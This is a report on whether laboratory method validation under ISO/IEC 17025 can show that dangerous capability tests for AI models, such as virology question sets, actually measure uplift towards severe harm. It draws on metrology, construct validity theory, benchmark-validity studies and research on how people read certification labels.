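# Method validation and the construct validity of dangerous capability tests for AI

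## What it means to validate a test method, and what a dangerous capability test is for

Method validation is how a laboratory shows with evidence that a test procedure performs well enough for the intended use of its results. It is routine in chemistry, engineering and medicine. To be accredited, meaning formally recognised by an authorised body as competent to perform a listed set of tests, a laboratory has to validate every method it did not take unchanged from a published standard. Dangerous capability tests are much newer. They are meant to show whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon. Companies and governments use these tests to decide which models people may have and on what terms, so it matters whether method validation can show that the tests are good enough for that use.

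Suppose a laboratory gives a model a set of questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and reports that it answered 60% of them correctly. A regulator reading the report wants to know whether a novice with no laboratory training would get further towards a weapon with this model than with a search engine and a library. The 60% could mislead her because the marking was careless, or because the score is unstable and the same test would give 48% next week. It could also mislead her even if the laboratory did everything right, because answering such questions may have little to do with helping novices. Laboratories have long experience of catching careless marking and unstable scores. The rest of this report is about whether their methods can also catch the other failure.

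### Measurand, verification, validation

OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), the official dictionary of measurement science, written by a joint committee of eight international bodies, defines a "measurand" as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the particular quantity subject to measurement, which left less room for a distinction between what a laboratory set out to measure and what it actually measured. In one of the current edition's examples, someone wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C, where the rod is slightly longer. A metrologist can correct for the difference using the physics of thermal expansion. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating a novice's chances of success from an AI model's answers to virology questions.

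A metrologist would accept the 60% as a measurement. *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* (Barwick, 2023), a guide for Eurachem, a European network concerned with the quality of chemical analysis, confirms that counting is a form of measurement. It is harder to specify what is being counted. Every description of a measurand leaves something out, and this sets a minimum uncertainty for the result, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty. In Barwick's example, "volume of liquid contained in a volumetric flask" has a larger definitional uncertainty than the volume of water in the same flask at 20 °C. Only a fuller definition can reduce that uncertainty, however careful the lab work. "The model's ability in virology" is a similarly loose description. "The share of these 200 questions that this version of the model answers correctly, with this prompt, no internet access and one attempt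 at each" is much tighter, but also much further from what the regulator asked.

Chemists often define the quantity they are measuring, the measurand, by the procedure used to measure it. For example, the European toy safety standard has a procedure for extracting lead from the paint on a toy, and the amount extracted depends on the solvent, the time and the temperature. The measurand is therefore the lead extracted by that procedure, and a different procedure would probably give a different figure. Barwick calls this an operationally defined measurand and considers it suitable for comparing results and making decisions, provided everyone follows the procedure strictly. A safety authority that relies on the figure still needs other evidence that the amount extracted is a sensible guide to how much lead a child would swallow.

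The committee defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements" and validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Validation is therefore one kind of verification. In Barwick's example, a laboratory buys an instrument, and the analyst verifies it by checking that it meets the manufacturer's specification. The laboratory then builds a measurement procedure around the instrument and agrees with a customer that the procedure must detect variations greater than 1% in the copper content of an alloy. The laboratory validates the procedure by checking that it can detect them.

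A test method is validated for a particular use. JCGM's online entry *2.45 validation* gives the example of a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure the concentration of nitrogen in water, and which may also be validated for human serum. The instrument and target element are the same, but serum is full of proteins and salts that clean water lacks, and a hospital may need a different accuracy from a waterworks. The evidence that justified the procedure for water is therefore not enough by itself to justify it for serum.

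The definition depends mainly on the word "adequate". Someone has to judge whether the requirements suit the use, but the definition gives no procedure for doing so, and who should judge is disputed. Barwick partly fills this gap by calling a procedure fit for purpose when it measures the intended quantity and the uncertainty of the result is acceptable. On that reading, a laboratory that has established its uncertainty but measured the wrong quantity has not finished validating its method.

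These terms are under revision. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between 21 April and 14 July 2026, keeps entries for both verification and validation. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and thought afterwards that metrology and AI need a shared terminology.

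### The duty to validate

Accredited laboratories must validate certain methods under clause 7.2.2 of ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), known as ISO/IEC 17025. OLAS, Luxembourg's accreditation body, quotes most of the clause in its *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019). The clause covers non-standard methods, methods the laboratory developed itself, and standard methods that it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. Validation must be "as extensive as is necessary to meet the needs of the given application". If the laboratory later changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. For a standard method that it uses unaltered, a neighbouring clause requires the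 laboratory only to verify that it can achieve the required performance.

A note to clause 7.2.2 lists techniques that a laboratory can use, singly or together:

- estimating bias and precision with reference standards or reference materials;
- assessing systematically the factors that influence the result;
- varying controlled conditions, such as the temperature of an incubator, to see whether the result holds;
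- comparing results with those of other validated methods;
- comparing results between laboratories;
- evaluating the uncertainty from theory and from practical experience of the method.

Checking results against what later happens outside the laboratory is not on the list. Nothing in the note forbids it either.

*7.2.2 Validation of Methods* also requires that a method's performance characteristics, as the laboratory assesses them for the intended use, be relevant to the customer's needs and consistent with the specified requirements. The laboratory must keep records, including a statement on the method's validity that details its fitness for the intended use.

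In answer to a question about whether a car manufacturer's in-house specification counts as a standard method, European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods* defines a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It should also be public and give some indication of the method's performance. The table in Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) requires a laboratory to validate any method it found in the scientific literature, with or without performance data. The virology questions, like any question set written by an AI company or an outside evaluator, would therefore need full validation, even if their designers had published them with a paper. For "ad hoc or special analyses", the Canadian table allows circumstances to limit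 the extent of validation, and an evaluator with a few days' access to an unreleased model might claim this exception.

### Performance characteristics

A laboratory needs more specific guidance than a clause that requires as much validation as necessary. Analytical chemists usually turn to *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (third edition, 2025, edited by H. Cantwell), one of Eurachem's most popular guides. The accompanying leaflet, Eurachem's *The importance of being fit for purpose* (2025), summarizes the procedure. The laboratory translates the customer's problem into an analytical requirement, meaning the performance a method would need to solve that problem. It then measures several performance characteristics and compares them with the requirement. Five of these characteristics matter most here.

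Selectivity is the degree to which a method responds to its target without interference from other things in the sample. Gas chromatography is more selective with a mass spectrometer than with a flame detector, because the spectrometer gives extra information about which substance is present. *Guide to Method Validation for Quantitative Analysis in Chemical Testing Laboratories* (2019), from the Irish accreditation body INAB, describes selectivity as the ability to measure only what the method is intended to measure. In the virology case, correct answers the model had memorised from a leaked copy of the test would be an interference.

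Precision is how closely repeated results agree. Chemists estimate it under increasingly varied conditions, first with one analyst over a short time, then within one laboratory over a longer period with different staff and equipment, and then across several laboratories. The idea applies easily to AI because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

Trueness is how closely the average of many results agrees with a reference value. In Barwick's example, a cement sample has a certified calcium oxide content of 63.23%. Ten measurements over six months averaged 63.53%, so the estimated bias was 0.3 percentage points. This estimate was possible because someone else had already established the correct value. The Standards Council of Canada requires laboratories to demonstrate accuracy by comparing their results with an independent known reference. The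 virology test's answer key can show that the marking is correct, but it doesn't provide a reference value for how much the model would help a novice. The laboratory may not have to address this problem, because OLAS marks trueness as not applicable to qualitative methods, and a test that ends in "threshold crossed" or "threshold not crossed" might be treated as qualitative.

The working range is the interval over which a method gives results of acceptable quality. Its upper limit is usually where the instrument's response flattens out. Question sets reach a similar limit when every new model scores close to 100%. Ruggedness is how little results change when conditions vary slightly. To test it, a chemist might shift the temperature by a degree or two, and an AI evaluator might reword the prompt.

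### What accreditation attests

A laboratory that fulfils ISO/IEC 17025 meets the technical and management requirements it needs to consistently deliver technically valid results, according to a joint communiqué from ISO and the two international associations of accreditation bodies, ILAC and IAF. Accreditation recognises the laboratory's competence as an organisation, but only for the tests listed in its scope. A laboratory can be accredited to test for lead in paint but not in blood. The scope can be worded quite precisely. When a laboratory in Luxembourg departs from an ISO method, OLAS, the country's accreditation body, lists the modified method as the laboratory's internal method according to that ISO standard.

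Accreditation bodies look at validation. OLAS, for example, grants accreditation only if the laboratory has completed its validation by the audit. Its technical auditors can ask for the validation file, which must end with a decision on whether the method is fit for purpose in its field of application. They also decide whether a method counts as standard. It is much less settled what the validation file for a dangerous capability test would need to contain.

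### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists faced the regulator's difficulty long before AI models existed, because there is no certified sample of anxiety to check a test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that testers postulate in people and assume their test performance reflects. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

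Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. A psychologist who uses it only to predict sweating need report only the correlation and the conditions under which it was obtained. If the psychologist goes on to claim that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can ask for other interpretations of the same correlation and for other evidence. Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validation becomes necessary whenever a tester reads a score as a measure of something not operationally defined. This is very close to Barwick's distinction, but it came nearly seventy years earlier. By this standard, a test score reported as the share of 200 questions answered correctly needs no construct validation, but it does if it is read as a measure of whether a model would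 help a novice make a weapon.

Since no single reference value exists, the evidence has to come from a web of expectations about how the construct relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called this web a nomological network. If the virology score reflects useful help, then models with higher scores should be better at guiding beginners through real laboratory work, and removing a model's knowledge of virology should lower both its score and the quality of its guidance. Each confirmed expectation adds some support. A failed one is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the expectation may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. For this reason, Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask without qualification whether a test is valid. An investigator validates a way of drawing inferences from the test's scores.

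Several kinds of evidence bear on validity, and four will recur in this report. Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the domain that the score is supposed to represent. If all the virology questions are about growing cells, but novices mostly fail at some other stage, the content is unbalanced however good each question is. Experts usually judge this by inspecting the items. Convergent evidence is agreement between the score and measures of the same construct that use a different method. For example, the question set and a practical exercise might rank a dozen models in much the same order. Discriminant evidence is a low correlation between the score and measures of things the test is not supposed to capture. If the virology score closely tracks scores on law examinations, it may be measuring general ability and little that is specific to virology. Donald Campbell and Donald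 Fiske argued in 1959 that testers need both convergent and discriminant evidence. Criterion evidence is a relation between the score and a criterion, which is an outcome that the score should predict and that is measured independently of the test. For the regulator, the natural criterion is what novices manage to do when they use the model.

### What dangerous capability tests decide

AI companies run dangerous capability tests to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it, such as filters on biology questions or limits on who may use it. Some have published policies in which a given level of capability triggers stronger safeguards. Governments that examine models before release use the results for similar reasons. These decisions depend on what might happen in the world, and a mistake could release a dangerous model without protections or needlessly keep a useful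 one from researchers.

The tests take three main forms. In a question set, the evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions and marks the answers against a key or marking scheme. In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a command line on a test network, and records how far it gets. In an uplift trial, the evaluator has some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with only the usual resources. The uplift is how much better the first group does. An uplift trial comes closest to answering the regulator's question, but even there the participants work on a harmless stand-in, because no one would run the harmful task itself as an experiment.

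All three depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full performance. The result can depend on how the evaluator words a prompt, unlike a chemist's measurement of lead in a sample. An evaluator who elicits poorly will report a low score for a capable model, and the score won't show that the elicitation was poor.

### The question

People disagree about whether the validation that ISO/IEC 17025 requires can show that a dangerous capability test measures what it is used to judge, such as how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Some say it cannot, and that accredited validation would give false assurance by lending authority to a score whose meaning nobody has established. Others reply that fit-for-purpose validation can include the missing evidence, because a laboratory that takes the intended use seriously has to show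 that its test serves that use. Another proposal would have an accreditation body judge whether the laboratory is competent and separate reviewers judge whether the method measures what it should.

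## The case that accredited validation gives false assurance

People who expect false assurance can grant that a good laboratory would run and document the virology test well, because their argument concerns what the regulator concludes from the result. It has four premises:

1. Validation checks a procedure against a stated quantity and stated requirements.
2. A laboratory that tests an AI model can state a narrow quantity, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly.
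3. The regulator's decision depends on a different quantity, uplift.
4. People who read the laboratory's certificate carry its authority over from the narrow quantity to uplift.

If all four are true, the regulator is more confident about uplift than the evidence justifies, even though nobody in the laboratory has made a mistake.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Validation means checking against requirements, and a percentage of correct answers is a different quantity from a change in what novices can do. ISO/IEC 17025 also lets laboratories choose a narrow quantity, and laboratories have good reason to, since narrow quantities are much cheaper to validate. But quantities that differ by definition can still move together. A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury, which closely tracks temperature. How closely test scores track uplift is therefore an empirical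 question. How people read certificates is also an empirical question, and the argument fails if they read them carefully.

The definition of validation leaves some room for disagreement, because it refers to requirements that are adequate for an intended use. UKAS (2022), the British accreditation body, lists the "validity and appropriateness of test methods" among the things it assesses, so an assessor could ask whether a model's answers to questions are an appropriate guide to uplift. But the laboratory defines the intended use, and it could define it as reporting how many questions in a set a model answers correctly. The question set is adequate for that use.

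Rebane (2025) warned in the chemistry lecture *Principles of method validation* that treating validation as a checklist "can give false assurance", especially to less experienced people. The lecture covers instruments that separate a mixture and identify its components by mass. For example, another compound in a real sample can reach the detector at the same time as the target and produce the same signal. Rebane recommends better validation, planned around the decision the result will support. For uplift, however, a laboratory has no reference value to check its results against.

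### What extra precision is worth

A laboratory could make a score much more precise without telling the regulator much more about uplift. Suppose the model answers 60% of 300 virology questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a large pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the percentage the model would get on the whole pool, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5.5 points. With 3,000 questions, it would extend only about 1.8 points.

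The regulator also needs to know how scores relate to uplift across different models. Suppose each model has a true benchmark ability, the percentage it would get on the whole pool, and that this ability has a correlation of 0.6 with uplift. (A correlation of 0 would make ability useless for predicting uplift from a straight line, and a correlation of 1 would make it a perfect predictor.) A model's actual score differs from its true ability by random error, so the score has a lower correlation with uplift:

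observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, meaning the extent to which they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random error is unrelated to uplift, so it does not change the covariance between scores and uplift. But it spreads the scores out, which increases their standard deviation and lowers the correlation. The variance of true ability equals the reliability times the variance of the scores, and a standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so random error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability.

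With a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.6 × 0.894, or 0.54. Raising the reliability to 0.99 increases the correlation to 0.6 × 0.995, or 0.60. Suppose the regulator uses the score to make the best straight-line prediction of each model's uplift. Her errors will have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the observed correlation and the unit is the standard deviation of uplift. That is 0.84 when r is 0.54 and 0.80 when r is 0.60, compared with 1 if she had no test.

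This small gain could require a much longer test. If the models' true abilities had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, the 300-question test would have a reliability of about 0.80, and reaching 0.99 would take about 7,400 questions. The interval around a score of 60% would shrink from 5.5 points either way to 1.1, a fivefold improvement that would look impressive in a validation file. But if uplift, measured as the increase in novices' success rate, had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, the regulator's 95% range for one model's uplift would shrink only from about 16.5 points either way to about 15.7.

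Most of this depends on the invented correlation of 0.6. The table gives the unexplained spread for other values.

| True correlation between ability and uplift | Unexplained spread at reliability 0.80 | Unexplained spread at reliability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

If the true correlation between score and uplift were 0.95, the extra questions would be worth paying for. The false-assurance argument therefore holds only if the correlation is moderate or low. A laboratory that validates only the score can't check this, because it never measures uplift.

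### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. When an evaluator reports that a model got 60%, it is often unclear which of the two the figure is supposed to estimate.

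Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. If only the 300 questions matter, the only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently on different runs, and a model that always gave the same answers would have none. If the 300 questions stand for a larger pool, uncertainty also comes from which questions the test designers happened to include. The 5.5 points calculated above are an interval for generalized accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the two using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a laboratory could correctly report that one model beat another on its questions when the evidence doesn't show that the model is better at questions of that kind.

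Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods do, but requires more assumptions about the data. This is useful to a laboratory that wants to state its measurand and uncertainty properly.

Generalized accuracy still doesn't measure uplift, because the larger pool contains only more questions of the same kind. Measuring it doesn't involve novices or a comparison with what they could have done using a search engine. One of NIST's results suggests that this could matter. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. NIST says this could be because different questions are hard for people and for models, or because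 the writers' labels were inaccurate. If the first explanation is right, a model could score well without helping much where people get stuck.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that many flawed measurements of a capability should together give a better estimate than any one of them. However, Kearns found that the capabilities that social scientists' standard methods extract from benchmark scores were often little more than stand-ins for model size. Kearns's own statistical method separates size from capability and was better at predicting scores on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it. But predicting one set of benchmark scores from another can't show that either set predicts what people do with the model.

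### Proxy tasks

*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how developers usually get from test results to a deployment decision. They work out how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. They take precautions if the model succeeds, but if it fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

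That inference depends on what Barnett and Thiergart call proxy task validity, which requires that a model that fails the proxy task also be unable to do the dangerous task. The virology questions would fail this condition if a model that answered them badly could still help a novice by suggesting an easier route that avoided the troublesome experiments. A high correlation between scores and uplift wouldn't rule this out, because it could hold across most models and still fail for the one that found another route.

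Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify the assumption for deliberate misuse, if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, which might approach a task in ways no human would think of. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Without such a defence, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

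It may be too much to require proof that a proxy test catches every dangerous model. Regulators in other fields seldom get proof that something cannot happen, and a proxy that missed one dangerous model in a hundred might still be worth having. But a regulator would need evidence that the miss rate was one in a hundred and not one in three, and repeating the proxy test more carefully would not provide it.

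Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. An evaluator can predict similar performance on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set. The paper also cites CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test on which evaluators found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

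A laboratory could have repeated the original procedure many times, kept getting something close to 5%, and validated the procedure for producing that figure. The figure would have correctly described what the model did in those tests, but it was badly wrong as a guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

### What benchmark designers check

Laboratories' ability to validate a narrow score would matter less if the people who design AI tests usually showed what their scores meant. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated whether they do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially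 modified benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, how they were scored and what its authors claimed.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers counted even fairly modest evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

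These figures support the premise that AI researchers often measure something narrow and make claims about something broad. They don't show how common this is among dangerous capability tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers and note that they may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Many dangerous capability tests are released this way. Coding the papers also took a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

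*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested whether HarmBench, a safety benchmark that scores models on refusing harmful requests, measures a single trait. In the models studied, one underlying dimension could not account for the pattern of responses, so the total score doesn't isolate a trait that could be called "harmful refusal". HarmBench tests willingness rather than capability, but a total score on a dangerous capability test could have the same defect, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal it.

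### Compliance records as evidence

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that has already occurred with self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. People used the reports to compare the safety of different companies' cars. But the companies had chosen their own roads, vehicles and testing strategies, so a company with few disengagements might have tested on easy roads. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity and did not design them for ranking companies.

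Lin and colleagues conclude that a measurement process can accurately record the events it was designed to and still fail to support a stronger claim about the system. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator starts with the decision and then specifies what evidence would support it. The contract would state, among other things, the capability, the conditions the claim applies to and who controlled the data.

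Like the disengagement reports, an accreditation file is compiled to show that a requirement has been met, and a regulator might later use the file to decide whether a model is dangerous. But the disengagement reports were a by-product of road testing, whereas a laboratory plans its validation study and could design it around the regulator's decision from the start. Lin and colleagues argue from one industry and do not measure how often readers make the mistake, so their paper shows how authority could carry over from one claim to another, but not that it usually does.

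### How people read certificates

Researchers do not appear to have studied how regulators, or anyone else, interpret an accreditation certificate for an AI test. This gap is the weakest part of the case for false assurance. The closest evidence, on labels on AI products and the approval of medicines, is mixed.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people about AI systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, hiring and route planning. A certification label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. The label was a real Swiss one with 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Reliability includes keeping the service running, but diagnostic accuracy is not one of the categories. People seem to have extended the label's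 authority to qualities it did not certify, although a patient might sensibly be more willing to use a service that protects her data. Some of the 12 people the researchers interviewed separately also saw that a label could ease worries about privacy more easily than worries about performance.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found in three experiments that a simple label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certification had a stronger effect. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less.

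Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an adviser, which was automated for most of them. Their trust depended very little on whether an agency had certified the automated adviser or a mathematical proof had verified it, and much more on whether the investment then succeeded. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally had no effect either, but did increase trust among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood seals for verification least and wanted verification most. If regulators behave similarly, a certificate from a national accreditation body, which they presumably trust, would be more persuasive than the average result suggests.

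All of these participants were ordinary users, and a regulator who reads certificates for a living may be more careful, but expertise is not complete protection. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, a review of research on drugs approved with limited evidence, reports that doctors often misjudge the strength of the evidence behind an approval, and so overestimate benefits and underestimate risks. In an interview study, *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, some participants assumed that an approved cancer drug was better than the standard treatment. Critics have also accused courts of giving too much weight to results from accredited forensic laboratories. AI regulators would probably make this kind of mistake sometimes, but nobody can say how often.

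### Would a clear statement of scope help?

Defenders of accreditation can reply that a certificate already specifies what it covers. UKAS's ISO/IEC 17025 certificates attest to technical competence "for a defined scope", which UKAS sets out in a separate schedule on its website. UKAS's *accreditation vs certification* (2020) advises customers to check that scope. A schedule for the virology test might read "percentage of correct answers, question set version 2, no internet access, one attempt per question". A regulator reading this schedule could hardly mistake the test for a measurement of uplift.

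She would have to look it up first, and the marketing encourages a broader reading. UKAS suggests in a brochure for testing customers that clients will have more confidence in a product if they know a competent independent laboratory has evaluated it. That confidence is reasonable for a toy that has passed a lead test, because the safety authority has already decided what result is acceptable. But nobody has established what score on a virology test makes an AI model acceptable.

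The wording of a scope statement would probably affect how well a regulator understands it. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a randomized trial with 311 women, compared official US information about an abortion drug with a version rewritten around the decisions a patient has to make. The women found the two equally readable but understood the rewritten one better (average comprehension scores were 6.34 and 5.40). By analogy, "this score has not been shown to predict how much the model helps a novice" would be more useful to the regulator than a precise description of the question set.

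More information does not always improve decisions. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people choose whether to hand over decisions to AI systems, some of which were poor. People who saw only an accuracy score for each system chose better than people who saw nothing. Another group saw both the accuracy score and a measure of data quality, which together gave them all the information they needed. This group avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The accuracy score helped because the researchers had made it a real, if incomplete, guide to quality, whereas it is disputed whether a dangerous capability score is a real guide to uplift.

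A good scope statement could therefore prevent false assurance, at least for readers who pay attention to the statement. The regulator would know that the laboratory had not measured uplift, but she would have no better evidence about uplift than before and would still have to decide whether to allow the model's release.

### Is validation necessary even if it is not enough?

Another reply is that an imprecise test can't be valid either, and the correlation formula supports this. If the 300 virology questions were cut to 30, the reliability in the invented example would fall from 0.80 to about 0.29, and the correlation between score and uplift would fall from 0.54 to 0.32. Even if true ability were perfectly correlated with uplift, that correlation would be only 0.53. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, describes reliability as necessary but insufficient, since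 a benchmark can keep producing the same score while leaving out much of what it should cover.

Ordinary laboratory checks would also catch some errors that look like problems of meaning. Caban (2026) reports in *Measurement Without Validity* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks on one benchmark for AI agents. Measuring repeatability wouldn't expose this error, because a fixed marking rule would give the same result every time. But chemists routinely run blank samples, which contain none of the substance they are looking for, to see whether the method detects something anyway. A do-nothing agent is the equivalent of a blank, and a laboratory that validated the test's selectivity would have tried one. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used even basic statistics, so AI evaluators could learn a lot from laboratory practice.

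The claim that reliability is necessary has one exception. If a model completes a dangerous task even once, and the evaluators have ruled out a fluke or an error in marking, they know that it can. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on capability. An unreliable test can therefore still give a regulator good reason to restrict a model, but reliability matters much more when the regulator treats a low score as a reason to release one.

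People who worry about false assurance can accept nearly all of this reply, since they never claimed that precision was useless. The remaining disagreement is about where to spend money. In the invented example, going from 30 questions to 300 reduces the unexplained spread in uplift from 0.95 to 0.84, while going from 300 to 7,400 reduces it only to 0.80. Replacing the 300 questions with 300 whose true correlation with uplift was 0.8 would reduce it to 0.70, but somebody would have to measure uplift to identify those questions.

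## The case that fit-for-purpose validation can include construct evidence

Defenders of fit-for-purpose validation agree that somebody has to measure uplift, and they think the laboratory should do it. In their view, if the regulator wants to know about uplift and the laboratory checks only that its scores are stable, the laboratory has validated the test for the wrong use.

### The intended-use reading

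The argument rests on the word "adequate" in the official definition of validation, under which a method's requirements must be adequate for its intended use. If the use is to judge whether a model would help novices, a requirement that repeated scores agree within two percentage points is not adequate, because scores could meet it and have nothing to do with uplift. Adequate requirements would have to cover the relation between scores and uplift, so the laboratory would need evidence about that relation. The same study would provide what a psychologist would call criterion evidence and a chemist would call validation data.

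Similarly, in *Validation*, the US Department of Energy uses a definition from a software standard that includes evidence that software "solves the right problem" as well as evidence that it satisfies its requirements. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same argument about AI, using a medical example. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues showed that an AI system for detecting eye disease agreed closely with ophthalmologists on past images. A clinic that wants the system to guide referrals or treatment still needs to validate it further in its own setting.

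Chemistry has a precedent for the study the laboratory would run. Thompson (2002), a set of validation guidelines from the international chemistry union IUPAC, includes a reference method among the possible sources of reference values for trueness. A chemist can test the same samples with a quick, inexpensive method and a slow, trusted one, and compare the results. For the virology test, the questions would serve as the quick method and an uplift trial would serve as the slow one. The trial would partly answer the complaint that uplift has no reference value, although people would first have to trust it.

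The definition doesn't say who must show that the requirements are adequate, so a laboratory with inadequate requirements might never find out that it has not validated its method. ISO/IEC 17025 partly addresses this problem by requiring a statement of fitness.

The US government treats construct validity as part of measurement science. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list open questions for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates leading AI models. They list construct validity first and call assessing it "a critical step in AI evaluation". Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on a model's accuracy on maths problems. They also want reproducible ways to find out whether AI can help people do realistic biological laboratory work. But they leave open how evaluators can develop construct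 validity, and they do not discuss accreditation.

### One account of measurement for physics and psychology

Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023), in *Measurement Across the Sciences*, give a theoretical basis for combining the two kinds of evidence. Mari is a metrologist who works on the international vocabulary, and Wilson and Maul work on educational and psychological testing. They want a single account of measurement that covers both temperature and reading ability.

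They judge a measurement by two qualities. Objectivity is the extent to which the result reflects only the intended property. Intersubjectivity is the extent to which different people, in different places and times, can interpret the result in the same way. A measurement can have one without the other. An uncalibrated instrument may respond only to the right property but give figures that nobody else can interpret, while a badly flawed measurement can produce a figure in standard units. The virology score might have intersubjectivity but little objectivity. Anyone can understand "180 out of 300", but if the regulator wants to know about uplift, it's unclear how much of the score reflects it.

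Mari and colleagues allow that a measurement can be bad, meaning not objective or intersubjective enough for its purpose, so the same result can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Metrologists use the term "target uncertainty" for the largest uncertainty a user can accept for the intended use. A measurement whose uncertainty exceeds the target is useless for that purpose.

In this account, a test's validity depends on how closely the property it responds to (the effective property) matches the property the user wants to know about (the intended property). In an ideally valid test, the two are the same. Mari and colleagues give the example of a reading test that is meant to measure comprehension of whole texts but only asks about single words or phrases, so its effective property is narrower than the intended one. In the virology case, the intended property is uplift, and the effective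 property is something like skill at answering written questions about failed experiments.

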